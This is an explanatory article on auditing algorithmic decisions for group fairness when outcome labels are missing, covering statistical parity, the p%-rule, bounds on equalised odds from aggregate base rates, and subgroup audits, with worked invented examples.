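# Statistical parity, conditional statistical parity and the p%-rule as tests of group fairness without outcome labels

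## What an auditor can see when correct answers are not recorded

Group fairness is a family of statistical tests for discrimination in decisions about people. An auditor calculates a rate, such as the share of applicants a lender accepts, separately for men and women or for several ethnic groups, and compares the results. The calculation is the same whether the decisions come from a machine-learning model, a points table or clerks with a rulebook. The groups are often defined by legally protected characteristics, such as race and gender, though *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online teaching text, notes that they need not be.

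Which test an auditor can run depends on the records. Think of them as a table with one row per person and up to four columns:

| Symbol | Column | Example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| A | Protected attribute: the characteristic that defines the groups | Sex |
| L | Legitimate factor: a characteristic that the audit accepts as a proper reason for different decisions | Income |
| Ŷ | Decision: the output of the system for this person | 1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal |
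| Y | Outcome label: a record of the correct answer for this person | 1 for repayment, 0 for default |

The hat on Ŷ conventionally marks an estimate, here of the outcome Y. A bank that grants a loan is in effect guessing that Y will be 1. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive a favourable decision, which anyone with columns A and Ŷ can calculate. The auditor needs Y to calculate a group's base rate, the share of its members whose outcome label is positive.

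Column L takes the most judgement to fill. In their survey *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi call such variables "explanatory". They give the example of an employer whose entire gap between male and female hiring rates comes from differences in education, which they say can be considered acceptable. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) uses the term "legitimate features" for the same idea. The data don't show which columns are legitimate, so somebody has to decide, and people disagree.

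### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

In machine learning, supervised methods learn from examples labeled with the correct answer, while unsupervised methods learn without those labels. Auditors have borrowed the term "unsupervised" for checks made when the outcome column, Y, is missing. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) divides the monitoring of a model in use into an unsupervised stage, before anyone acts on its predictions, and a supervised stage, once outcomes have come in.

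Aequitas, an open-source audit toolkit, makes the same division. The user must supply decisions and at least one attribute, such as race or sex, but needs an outcome column only for measures based on errors. Without that column, Aequitas calculates just two results, under the heading "Unsupervised Fairness", and their names are misleading. Its Impact Parity result compares selection rates, which most researchers call statistical parity. Its Statistical Parity result compares each group's share of all the people selected, so it depends on the size of the groups.

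Impact Parity and Statistical Parity give opposite results in the toolkit's own demonstration. It uses COMPAS, a risk score from the American criminal courts, where a decision of 1 is unfavorable because it marks a defendant as medium or high risk. The score put 30% of the 637 Hispanic defendants and 35% of the 2,454 white defendants in that category. The ratio between those rates is 0.86, above the toolkit's threshold of 0.8, so the decisions pass Impact Parity. But because there were fewer Hispanic defendants, they made up only 6% of everyone marked as medium or high risk, compared with 26% for white defendants, so the same decisions fail Statistical Parity.

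"Unsupervised" can also mean that column A is missing because the auditor does not know which group anyone belongs to, often because privacy law restricts data on ethnicity or religion. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) presents an "unsupervised bias detection tool" for this case. The tool sorts people into clusters by their other characteristics, repeatedly splitting the cluster in which a chosen measure varies most. It then tests whether the most unusual cluster really differs from everyone else, and human experts interpret what that cluster means. The chosen measure may or may not use Y, so an audit can be unsupervised in either sense or both.

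"Decision-only audit" is a safer name for an examination that has A and Ŷ, perhaps L as well, and no Y.

### Why the outcome column is empty

Some tasks have no correct answers to record. A clear example is clustering, in which a program groups people or things by similarity. If a retailer uses it to sort customers into six segments by shopping habits, no fact about a customer makes any one segment correct. *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) states that fairness is harder to evaluate without labels because there is no ground truth, the field's term for correct answers.

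Researchers therefore look at how groups are distributed across clusters or decisions. *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (2018) gives each data point a colour for its protected class and seeks a balance of colours within every cluster. *Fair Labeled Clustering* (2022) also covers how the clusters are used, with the example of a company that assigns each one an advertised deal of mediocre, good or excellent quality. Several clusters may get the same quality of deal, so customers would notice each group's share of the good deals rather than its share of each cluster. Assigning a customer to a cluster effectively decides which deal they get, so proportional shares across the deals amount to statistical parity.

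Advert delivery is similar. A platform chooses which of the users an advertiser wants to reach will see an advert for a flat, and no record could show who ought to have seen it. In January 2023 the US Department of Justice announced an agreement with Meta, the owner of Facebook, over housing adverts. The department's complaint concerned the variance, by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity, between the users eligible to see an advert and the users who saw it. Meta built a system to reduce that variance. Guidehouse, which reviewed Meta's compliance, checked how the company sampled the eligible audience and computed the variance. It also checked Meta's use of BISG, a method that estimates race from a person's surname and place of residence. Guidehouse could therefore audit the system even though column A held estimates and column Y did not exist.

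The issue also arises with job adverts. In Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 interview *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, the Dutch lawyer Berty Bannor said that a decision of the Netherlands' human rights institute had confirmed sex discrimination in how Meta shows job adverts to users.

Column L also matters for job adverts, because the men and women in an audience may differ in their qualifications. An outsider cannot look up each user's qualifications. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) avoids this problem by running two adverts at the same time for similar jobs, at two companies whose existing workforces differ in their mix of men and women. The jobs need much the same qualifications, so qualifications cannot explain why one advert would reach mostly men and the other mostly women. The test found a skew of this kind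 on Facebook but not on LinkedIn.

Hiring is harder to classify, since the data often do contain a column headed Y. Makhlouf and colleagues illustrate their survey with twelve invented job applicants, each labelled as hired or rejected. The label records the recruiter's decision, not whether it was right, so they class hiring among the settings with no ground truth, unlike the diagnosis of a disease, where a blood test can supply the answer. Whether a correct answer exists can depend on how one defines the outcome. There is none to find if a college treats "admitted" as the outcome, but there is one if it uses "graduated with high grades", though the college has to wait for it.

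The second reason Y can be missing is that the outcome has not happened yet, and lending is the standard example. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, imagine a bank with more mortgage applications than it can investigate. The bank uses a model to pre-select applicants who look likely to repay the mortgage in due time, which they suggest could be ten years. An auditor who examined this year's pre-selection would not have the labels until the mid-2030s.

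Some systems record correct answers for only some people. An inspectorate, for example, finds out whether a claim was improper by checking it, and it cannot check every claim. Holstege and colleagues studied the grants of 298,882 Dutch students, but outcome labels existed only for the 3,179 (about 1%) whose cases officials had reviewed by hand. These are called selective labels because an earlier decision determined which people would have a correct answer recorded.

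Loan outcomes are incomplete as well as delayed. Mougan Navarro notes that when the term is over, the lender can collect outcomes for the people who got a loan but has none for the people it turned away. Waiting longer does not supply the missing outcomes. An audit of errors under Aequitas requires the actual outcome of every individual in the population under consideration, which is much more than most lenders or inspectorates have.

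### One thousand applicants

In an invented example, a delivery company uses software to select among 1,000 applicants, half men and half women, for a range of jobs, some of which involve driving. The auditor knows each applicant's sex (A), whether the applicant holds a driving licence (L) and whether the software selected them (Ŷ).

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
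| Men with a licence | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Men without a licence | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All men | 500 | 260 | 52% |
| Women with a licence | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| Women without a licence | 350 | 70 | 20% |
| All women | 500 | 160 | 32% |

The software selects 52% of men and 32% of women. It selects men and women at the same rate among licence holders, and also among people without a licence. The overall gap arises because 80% of the men hold a licence, compared with 30% of the women.

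Column Y, which would record whether each applicant would do the job well, is blank in all 1,000 rows because nobody has started work. The 420 people the software selected are presumably a mixture of good and bad choices, and the 580 it rejected must include some who would have been excellent. The auditor cannot calculate from the table above how many of the selections or rejections were right.

### Which columns each criterion needs

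The main criteria use the notation P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) for the probability that a member of group a receives a favourable decision. The auditor holds everything after the bar fixed.

- Statistical parity, or demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group.
- Conditional statistical parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, L = l) is the same for every group, at each value l of the legitimate factor.
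- The p%-rule: the lowest group's selection rate is at least p per cent of the highest group's. With p at 80 this is the four-fifths rule of United States employment guidelines.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), the true positive rate, is the same for every group.
- Equalised odds: the true positive rate is the same for every group, and so is the false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a).
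- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a), the share of selected people whose outcome is positive, is the same for every group.
- Calibration across groups: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) is the same for every group, at each value s of the score S from which the system derives its decision.

Definitions of predictive parity vary slightly. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) mentions that some authors also want it to hold among the people who were turned down, so that a refusal is equally reliable in each group.

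With more than two groups, an auditor can report the largest difference between any two selection rates, or the smallest ratio. *Group Fairness Metrics* gives a synthetic hiring example in which a model selects 23% of the men, 15% of the women and 11% of the non-binary applicants, so the largest difference is 12 percentage points and the smallest ratio is 0.48. The example uses fairlearn, a Python library whose general-purpose function for comparing groups takes a column of true outcomes as an input, but the code for selection rates has the comment "is ignored" next to that input.

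A few other measures also need no outcome labels. Mougan Navarro lists individual fairness and counterfactual fairness among them. Neither compares the rates of groups, and each needs something that an ordinary audit table does not hold: a measure of how alike two people are in the case of individual fairness, and a causal model for counterfactual fairness. For the group criteria, the four columns are enough, plus the score where calibration is at issue:

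| Criterion | A | L | Ŷ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Needed | – | Needed | – |
| Conditional statistical parity | Needed | Needed | Needed | – |
| p%-rule | Needed | – | Needed | – |
| Equal opportunity | Needed | – | Needed | Needed |
| Equalised odds | Needed | – | Needed | Needed |
| Predictive parity | Needed | – | Needed | Needed |
| Calibration across groups | Needed | – | Score S in place of Ŷ | Needed |

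## Why equalised odds and equal opportunity cannot be computed without outcome labels

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity as tests of discrimination for systems that learn from labelled examples, such as a credit score based on the records of past borrowers. The paper therefore assumes that whoever runs the tests has data on the decision Ŷ, the protected attribute A and the outcome Y.

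Equalised odds requires Ŷ and A to be independent conditional on Y. In lending, for example, knowing someone's sex should not help you guess whether the lender accepted them, either among people who would repay or among people who would default. When the outcome is binary, this means that the true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), and the false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), must each be equal across groups.

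Equal opportunity drops the condition on false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues propose it for cases where Y = 1 is the "advantaged" outcome, such as not defaulting on a loan. It requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whatever their group, but does not restrict how the lender treats everyone else.

Dropping that condition can make a large difference. Makhlouf and colleagues give an extreme hiring example with 3 women and 97 men. The employer hires one of the two qualified women and one of the two qualified men, so the true positive rate is 50% for both groups and equal opportunity holds. But the employer also hires 94 of the 95 unqualified men and rejects the only unqualified woman. The false positive rate is therefore 99% for men and zero for women, which is close to the largest possible gap, so equalised odds fails.

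Both formulas condition on Y. To calculate the true positive rate for men, an auditor has to divide the number of qualified men who were successful by the number of qualified men, and the auditor cannot count either group without column Y.

Hardt and colleagues call their criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of Y, A and Ŷ, and not on what the other data mean or how the model works. When all three are yes-or-no variables, eight counts describe that distribution, such as the number of qualified men selected and the number of unqualified men selected. A decision-only audit has four totals (men selected, men rejected, women selected, women rejected), each the sum of two of the eight counts. Splitting the totals into those counts requires the true labels, and *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on privacy-preserving audits, calls access to them "a strong assumption".

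### Two ways to fill in the blank column

The delivery company's table shows how much those four totals leave undetermined. The company's software selected 260 of 500 men and 160 of 500 women, and nobody knows which of the 1,000 applicants would do the job well. We can call those who would do it well "qualified" and fill in column Y with invented labels in two different ways.

| | Men, first filling | Women, first filling | Men, second filling | Women, second filling |
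|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 252 | 132 | 200 | 125 |
| Qualified, rejected | 168 | 88 | 50 | 125 |
| Unqualified, selected | 8 | 28 | 60 | 35 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 72 | 252 | 190 | 215 |
| All selected | 260 | 160 | 260 | 160 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 24% | 14% |

In the first filling, 420 men and 220 women are qualified, and the software satisfies equalised odds exactly. In the second, 250 men and 250 women are qualified. The software selects 200 of those men and 125 of those women, so equal opportunity fails by 30 percentage points and equalised odds also fails.

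The software's decisions are identical in the two fillings, so any calculation that uses only A and Ŷ must give the same answer for both. Equalised odds holds in one filling but not in the other, so no such calculation can test for it, and the same goes for equal opportunity. The licence column doesn't help, because there are many ways to spread these labels over people with and without a licence while keeping the totals. A larger sample wouldn't help either, because both fillings would scale up in the same proportions.

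The two fillings rank the other way round on predictive parity, which compares the share of selected people who turn out to be qualified. In the first filling, 97% of the selected men and 83% of the selected women are qualified, a gap of 14 points. In the second, the figures are 77% and 78%. So the auditor can't assume that all the error-based criteria would agree.

### What a known base rate adds

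An auditor with no individual outcome labels may still know a group's base rate, perhaps from official statistics. This narrows the range of possible true and false positive rates for the group, though often not by much.

Let s be a group's selection rate and b its base rate. The share of the group that is both qualified and selected can't be larger than s or larger than b. It also can't be smaller than s + b − 1, because if the qualified and the selected together come to more than the whole group, some people must be in both sets. Dividing by b gives the possible range of the true positive rate:

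max(0, (s + b − 1)/b) ≤ TPR ≤ min(1, s/b)

For the delivery company, suppose that men and women have the same base rate:

| Base rate of both groups | Men's true positive rate | Women's true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 50% | 4% to 100% | 0% to 64% |
| 90% | 47% to 58% | 24% to 36% |

At a base rate of 50%, the gap in true positive rates could be anything from a 60-point advantage for qualified women to a 100-point advantage for qualified men. At 90%, the ranges of possible true positive rates for men and women don't overlap, so equal opportunity fails whatever the labels turn out to be. With these selection rates, the same is true for any shared base rate above 80%. When nearly everyone is qualified, nearly everyone rejected is qualified too, so a gap in selection rates is almost the same as a gap in true positive rates.

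Equalised odds demands more than equal opportunity, so it is easier to refute. A group's selection rate is an average of its two error-based rates, weighted by how many of its members are qualified:

s = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

If equalised odds holds, men and women share one true positive rate and one false positive rate. Write the equation once for each group, subtract, and the result is an identity that *Fairness Metrics* also derives:

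s(men) − s(women) = (TPR − FPR) × (b(men) − b(women))

In the first filling, TPR − FPR is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the base rates of 84% and 44% differ by 0.4. The product of these differences is 0.2, which equals the gap between the selection rates of 52% and 32%.

TPR − FPR can't be more than 1, so the software's 20-point gap is compatible with equalised odds only if the base rates differ by at least 20 points. An auditor who had good reason to think that the men and women were equally qualified could conclude, without any individual labels, that equalised odds had failed. The auditor still couldn't tell whether the true positive rates, the false positive rates or both were unequal. If both base rates are 50%, the true positive rates may be equal, but then the false positive rates must be 40 points apart.

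At the other extreme, suppose the 420 people selected are exactly the 420 who are qualified. The base rates are then 52% and 32%. For both sexes, the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero, so equalised odds holds. Any perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues regard as one of the criterion's advantages.

### Bounds from aggregate figures

Sabato and Yom-Tov (2026) take this reasoning much further in *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics*. They assume that the auditor knows each group's share of the population, base rate and selection rate.

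Their introductory example has two regions of equal size. In the left region, 30% of people are truly positive and the classifier marks 50% as positive. In the right region, both figures are 70%. If the classifier makes as few mistakes as these figures allow, it misclassifies 10% of people overall. Its false positive rate is then 29% on the left and zero on the right, which violates equalised odds. The classifier could instead satisfy equalised odds, with a false positive rate of 35% and a false negative rate of 15% in both regions, but it would then misclassify 25% of people. Both possibilities fit the aggregate figures, but no classifier that fits them can satisfy equalised odds and also be right 90% of the time.

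Sabato and Yom-Tov define unfairness relative to a single baseline, one pair of error rates for everybody. It is the smallest share of the population that the classifier must be treating differently from that baseline. Their algorithm finds the lowest value consistent with the aggregate figures, either of unfairness alone or of a weighted sum of unfairness and the error rate.

In the delivery company example, if men and women are equally qualified, any single baseline would select the same share of each sex, which here means equal numbers. The software selects 260 men and 160 women, so it must depart from the baseline for at least 100 people, making unfairness at least 10%.

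In a more realistic application, Sabato and Yom-Tov marked Bing users as probably having a certain cancer if they searched for phrases such as "diagnosed with" and its name. They had only the number of marked users in each US state and the official incidence of the disease there, with no medical records for the users. These figures were enough to show that the method could not satisfy equalised odds across states. For stomach cancer, the share of people it treated differently from the baseline was at least 35% as large as the share with the disease, and for breast cancer at least 12%.

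Sabato and Yom-Tov tested how close such bounds come to the true unfairness by training more than 800 classifiers on 1990 US census records, for which they had the labels, and measuring fairness across the states where people worked. The median bound was 48% of the true unfairness for linear classifiers and 23% for decision trees.

With only two groups, the results are often much worse. On the Adult data set, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, one classifier had a true unfairness of 5.10% between men and women, but the bound was 0.52%. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, the true unfairness between African-American and Caucasian defendants was 10.44%, and the bound was 3.34%.

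A classifier that satisfies equalised odds has two unknowns, its true positive rate and its false positive rate, and each group gives one equation, the weighted average above. The most common audits compare two groups, men with women or a minority with a majority. Two equations in two unknowns usually have a solution, so the figures in these audits usually fit a fair classifier, whether or not the real one is fair. Fifty states give fifty equations, and a single pair of rates is unlikely to satisfy them all unless the classifier treats the states alike. The groups also have to be of a reasonable size. Adult has five racial categories, but nearly everyone in it is white or black, and the bound there was 0.27% when the true figure was 4.79%.

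*Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2022) extends the approach to decisions with more than two possible results. Equal opportunity would need a separate algorithm, which Sabato and Yom-Tov do not provide. The approach also requires trustworthy base rates. Health agencies publish these for cancer incidence by state, but there is no published figure for the share of a delivery company's applicants who would have been good at the job.

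An auditor can also try to estimate the missing labels, but this requires some real ones. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025), for example, simulates audits with 1,000 labelled records and 20,000 unlabelled ones. Selective labels, which cover only the people the system accepted, are not enough because the true positive rate also depends on the qualified people it rejected. Statistical parity needs only selection rates, which an auditor can estimate directly, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves it out of its study for that reason.

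### When statistical parity and equalised odds can both hold

An auditor without labels can check statistical parity but not equalised odds. Neither criterion implies the other, and the two usually conflict. Statistical parity makes the left side of the identity zero, so the right side must also be zero. This requires either equal base rates or TPR = FPR, where the latter means that qualified people are no more likely to be successful than unqualified ones.

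Bargh and colleagues prove the same result and apply it to their imaginary mortgage bank. Of 8,000 applicants, 6,000 have been in the workforce for a long time and 2,000 are young workers. A third of the experienced group would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the young group. The bank could run its model in several ways, four of which appear here, with the figure for experienced workers before the one for young workers:

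| Version | True positive rates | False positive rates | Selection rates | Statistical parity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | Holds | Holds |
| B | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% | Fails | Holds |
| C | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% | Holds | Fails |
| D | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 35%, 35% | Holds | Fails |

Version A satisfies both criteria, but it picks 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, so it is no more useful to the bank than choosing applicants at random.

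Bargh and colleagues also draw this as a graph, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. If you fix a group's base rate and selection rate, its possible pairs of rates lie on a downward-sloping line, because every place that goes to an unqualified applicant leaves one fewer for a qualified applicant. The slope depends on the base rate, so when two groups have the same selection rate but different base rates, their lines cross at exactly one point. Version A is at that point, where the true and false positive rates both equal the selection rate.

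To an auditor without outcome labels, versions A and C look the same because both select 30% of each group, yet C lets through 26% of the young workers who would fail to repay on time and only 10% of the experienced ones. B looks like the unfair one, although it is the only useful version that satisfies equalised odds. Bargh and colleagues conclude that selection rates can be equal when error rates are not, and vice versa. They want auditors to investigate base rates, or at least estimate whether they differ between groups, before relying on statistical parity. They criticise the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights because its framework for assessing risk profiling recommends a form of statistical parity without explicitly mentioning error rates.

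Equal opportunity is easier to reconcile with statistical parity. Version C satisfies both, with a true positive rate of 70% and a selection rate of 30% in each group, even though the base rates differ. The false positive rates also differ between the groups, but equal opportunity does not constrain them.

The incompatibility concerns exact equality, so it can overstate the conflict in practice. Under equalised odds, the gap in selection rates can never be larger than the gap in base rates. If the base rates of two groups differ by three points, their selection rates differ by at most three points, which would worry few people. The conflict becomes serious when base rates are far apart, and better predictions make it worse. In the first filling, the base rates differ by 40 points and the selection rates by 20. If the company improved its software until the true positive rate was 90% and the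 false positive rate 5% for both sexes, the selection rates would differ by 34 points.

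## The case for equal selection rates: statistical parity

Statistical parity requires the decision Ŷ and the protected attribute A to be independent: knowing an applicant's sex should not help you guess whether the software selected them. For a yes-or-no decision this comes down to equal selection rates, and auditors usually measure any departure from it as a difference:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman)

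The delivery company's software selected 52% of the men and 32% of the women, a difference of 20 percentage points. Few real systems would have a difference of exactly zero, so Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, define parity to allow an absolute difference of up to some tolerance ε. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) keeps the sign of the difference, because an absolute difference doesn't show which group has the higher selection rate.

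Some systems choose among more than two decisions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, handle these with the total variation distance. It takes the gap between the two groups for every possible decision a, adds up the gaps and halves the total:

D = ½ Σ |P(Ŷ = a | A = man) − P(Ŷ = a | A = woman)|

Suppose the delivery company offers driving jobs to the selected applicants who hold a licence, and depot jobs to the other people it selects:

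| Decision | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving job | 48% | 18% | 30 points |
| Depot job | 4% | 14% | 10 points |
| Rejection | 48% | 68% | 20 points |

Half of 60 is 30, so the distance is 30 points. It exceeds the 20-point difference in selection rates because women who get a job are also more likely than men who get one to end up in the depot. The distance always equals the largest gap between the groups in how often they receive a decision from any given set. Here the largest gap comes from the set containing only driving jobs. With two possible decisions, the distance equals the difference in selection rates.

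Because independence is symmetric, selection rates are equal across groups exactly when each group's share of the people selected equals its share of the applicants, as Bargh and colleagues prove. Dutch researchers have compared these shares to study student grants and the overrepresentation of minorities in the criminal justice system. At the delivery company, women are 50% of the applicants and 38% of the people selected.

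The equivalence fails when parity is only approximate. Dwork and colleagues state that if selection rates differ by at most ε, the two groups' shares of the people selected also differ by at most ε. The delivery company is a counterexample, since its selection rates differ by 20 points but the shares, 62% and 38%, differ by 24. The discrepancy grows when a system selects few people. If the company took 2% of the men and 1% of the women, the rates would differ by one point, but two thirds of its recruits would be men. This is one reason some auditors prefer a ratio.

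### What parity has in its favour

If the outcome labels contain more mistakes about one group than another, those mistakes carry over into every error-based criterion but don't change selection rates. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend statistical parity when the labels are untrustworthy, as with arrest records from places where the police watch minorities more closely.

Parity also catches discrimination that works through a stand-in for the protected attribute. The delivery company's software could produce the same 20-point gap without ever seeing anyone's sex, if it went only by driving licences. Dwork and colleagues call a characteristic that carries the same information as the protected attribute a "redundant encoding". In redlining, lenders use addresses this way, refusing services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of colour.

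In a less deliberate example, according to Makhlouf and colleagues, St George's Hospital Medical School automated its screening of applicants using records of earlier decisions by staff. Staff had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native speakers made more often, so the system came to link race, birthplace and address with rejection. The link persisted after non-native speakers' English had improved. An auditor who compared selection rates by birthplace would have seen a gap without working out which column caused it. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, note that the auditor need not even know that the other columns exist. But the auditor cannot tell from the gap alone whether the company has a good reason to care about driving licences.

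Almost anyone can check for statistical parity. A trade union or a journalist needs only the delivery company's totals for men and women, not access to its software or individual files.

These are practical advantages, but some defenders also hold that justice requires equal rates. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, examine the assumptions behind that view. Suppose an employer judges applicants' ability from evidence such as a CV and an interview. If men and women are equally able and the evidence understates women's ability, equal selection rates correct the error. Researchers call this outlook "We're All Equal". Under the opposing outlook, "What You See Is What You Get", the evidence is accurate, and forcing the rates to match means passing over more able people for less able ones.

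Hertweck and colleagues add an earlier stage, the potential people are born with. Someone might accept that two groups now differ in ability, blame unequal schools, and still want equal selection rates because they consider the difference unjust. More accurate tests would not resolve this objection, since it doesn't depend on measurement error.

An example from Makhlouf and colleagues shows both the appeal of this position and its drawback. An employer has 9 jobs for 20 men, 16 of them qualified, and 20 women, 2 of them qualified. To satisfy equalised odds, it hires 8 of the men and 1 of the women. If the jobs pay well, the men's families can afford better schooling and the gap passes to the next generation. Parity would mean splitting the jobs about evenly, which Makhlouf and colleagues expect to narrow the gap over time. But if 4 of the jobs go to women, at least 2 of those women will be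 unqualified.

### Systems with no correct output

Balanced representation in every cluster is still the most common definition of fair clustering, according to *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (2026). Davidson and Ravi (2022) use this idea in *Towards Auditing Unsupervised Learning Algorithms and Human Processes For Fairness* to audit any division of people into classes, whether made by an algorithm or a committee.

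Davidson and Ravi's audit checks each class for a combination of protected characteristics that is rarer there than in the other classes by more than a margin an expert sets. It searches combinations because single attributes can mislead. For example, an employer might offer jobs to a fair share of women and a fair share of married people but to no married women. Davidson and Ravi ran the audit on clusters of census data from an algorithm designed to be fair on one attribute. The data covered four attributes: gender, education, marital status and occupation. The audit found between three and five unfair combinations of the other attributes, whichever one the algorithm had balanced.

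Counting only how many of a group's members are in each class treats all classes as equally desirable, which is wrong for, say, a credit card company that offers each class of customer a different bonus. Davidson and Ravi therefore propose a second test that gives each class a value. In their example, a group has 8 members in a population of 32. Six are in a class of 24 people where each place is worth 1, and two are in a class of 8 where each place is worth 4. The group makes up a quarter of both classes, so it passes the first test. It fails the second because its places are worth a total of 14, while the expected total would be 20 if its members were equally likely to land in either class.

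The group's places are worth 1.75 each on average, the same as everyone else's, which weakens the example. The benchmark of 20 does not account for the small size of the valuable class, so every group would fall short of its own benchmark by the same 30%. When parity holds exactly in every class, no group can fall behind another, whatever values the classes are given. The values matter when an audit tolerates small gaps and a group's shortfalls are all in the most valuable classes.

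Davidson and Ravi also applied the second test to California's 53 congressional districts. They built an artificial population to match census figures on 13 characteristics and valued each district by its local property taxes per person. They then looked for groups that received at least 20% less than they would under random assignment to districts. The 100 simplest such groups clustered in a few districts, including those around Oakland and Fresno, and most involved race. The example shows that the test can be used to audit a human process with many classes and groups, but the results are poor evidence against whoever drew the map, because district boundaries don't decide where people live or how much property tax their area raises.

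### The difficulty of checking many groups

Kearns and colleagues give the standard example of why combinations of race and gender matter. In a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, a system selects every black man, every white woman and nobody else. It therefore selects 50% of each race and 50% of each gender. Separate audits of race and gender would both show perfect parity, even though the system selects no black women.

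With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d such combinations. Kearns and colleagues show that the sample needed to estimate all the rates grows only in proportion to d, so the main obstacle is computing time rather than data. They prove that finding a badly treated group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than chance, even if no rule predicts them perfectly. If a rule about race, age and gender helps to predict who gets rejected, the people it picks out are the group the auditor is looking for. Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple kinds of rule, so auditing is too. In practice, standard machine-learning methods often find good rules, and an auditor can use the same methods.

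Davidson and Ravi prove a similar result for their first test, which is NP-complete even with two classes. This means no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They argue that this is a strength because a company that fails the audit can't easily pass it by moving a few people around.

That seems too optimistic. The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and 13 yes-or-no characteristics make only 8,192 combinations, which a laptop can check one by one. A company could also pass by assigning people to classes at random, at least when the groups are fairly large. When only one protected attribute matters, repairing a clustering is easy. Davidson and Ravi's *Making Existing Clusterings Fairer* had already given an efficient way to do it with minimal changes. *Towards Fair Representation* (2025) addresses the related task of turning any clustering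 into the nearest fair one.

Later theoretical results have mostly confirmed that the general problem is hard. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) gives an efficient method for a variant of the problem and proves that such methods can't extend far. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) strengthens the negative results for groups defined by a weighted score of several attributes. It also notes much progress on cases where the groups are few enough to list.

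Most real audits are of that kind, and the tools for them have improved. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) uses mixed-integer optimisation, an exact search technique, to find the combination of attributes whose share differs most between two sets of people, such as the selected and the rejected. The auditor can set a minimum group size, which matters because small groups are often a bigger problem than computing time. Eight yes-or-no attributes would divide the delivery company's 1,000 applicants into 256 groups of about four people each.

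### Three unfair systems that satisfy parity

Dwork and colleagues call statistical parity inadequate as a general notion of fairness and give three examples in which parity holds but individuals fare badly. Their examples include no figures, so the numbers here are invented.

They call the first "reduced utility". Suppose 100 people from a minority and 100 from the majority apply to a firm, and half of each group studied engineering and half finance. In the minority, families steer talented children towards engineering, so 40 of the 50 engineering graduates are talented, but only 10 of the 50 finance graduates are. In the majority, these numbers are reversed. A firm that doesn't know this hires all the finance graduates. It takes 50% of each group, but gets 40 talented people from the majority and 10 from the minority.

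The second is the "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which a firm picks unqualified members of a group and later cites their poor results as a reason to stop hiring from it. Suppose the delivery company closes its gap by accepting 100 of the 340 women it rejected. Under the second invented set of labels, 125 of those 340 would do the job well. The company would then select 260 men and 260 women, however it chose the extra 100:

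| How the company picks the extra women | Selected women who do the job well | Selected men who do the job well |
|---|---|---|
| Only qualified women | 225 of 260 (87%) | 200 of 260 (77%) |
| At random | About 162 of 260 (62%) | 200 of 260 (77%) |
| Only unqualified women | 125 of 260 (48%) | 200 of 260 (77%) |

An employer can satisfy statistical parity and still treat a group unfairly, even without malice. Makhlouf and colleagues describe the "laziness" of an employer who chooses men carefully and women at random. Dwork and colleagues mention firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the best ones.

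"Subset targeting" is possible because parity for a group doesn't guarantee parity within it. Suppose an advertiser must show an advert to the same share of HIV-positive people as of everyone else, and that share is 20%. If 20 of every 100 HIV-positive people have AIDS, the advertiser can comply by showing the advert to all of those 20 and to none of the other 80.

A defender of statistical parity can point out that it holds in all three examples. The examples show that a system can pass the test and still be unfair, which matters a lot to anyone who wants to use parity to certify fairness. But since none of them involves a gap in selection rates, they don't show that a 20-point gap is harmless, and an auditor can still treat a gap as a reason to investigate.

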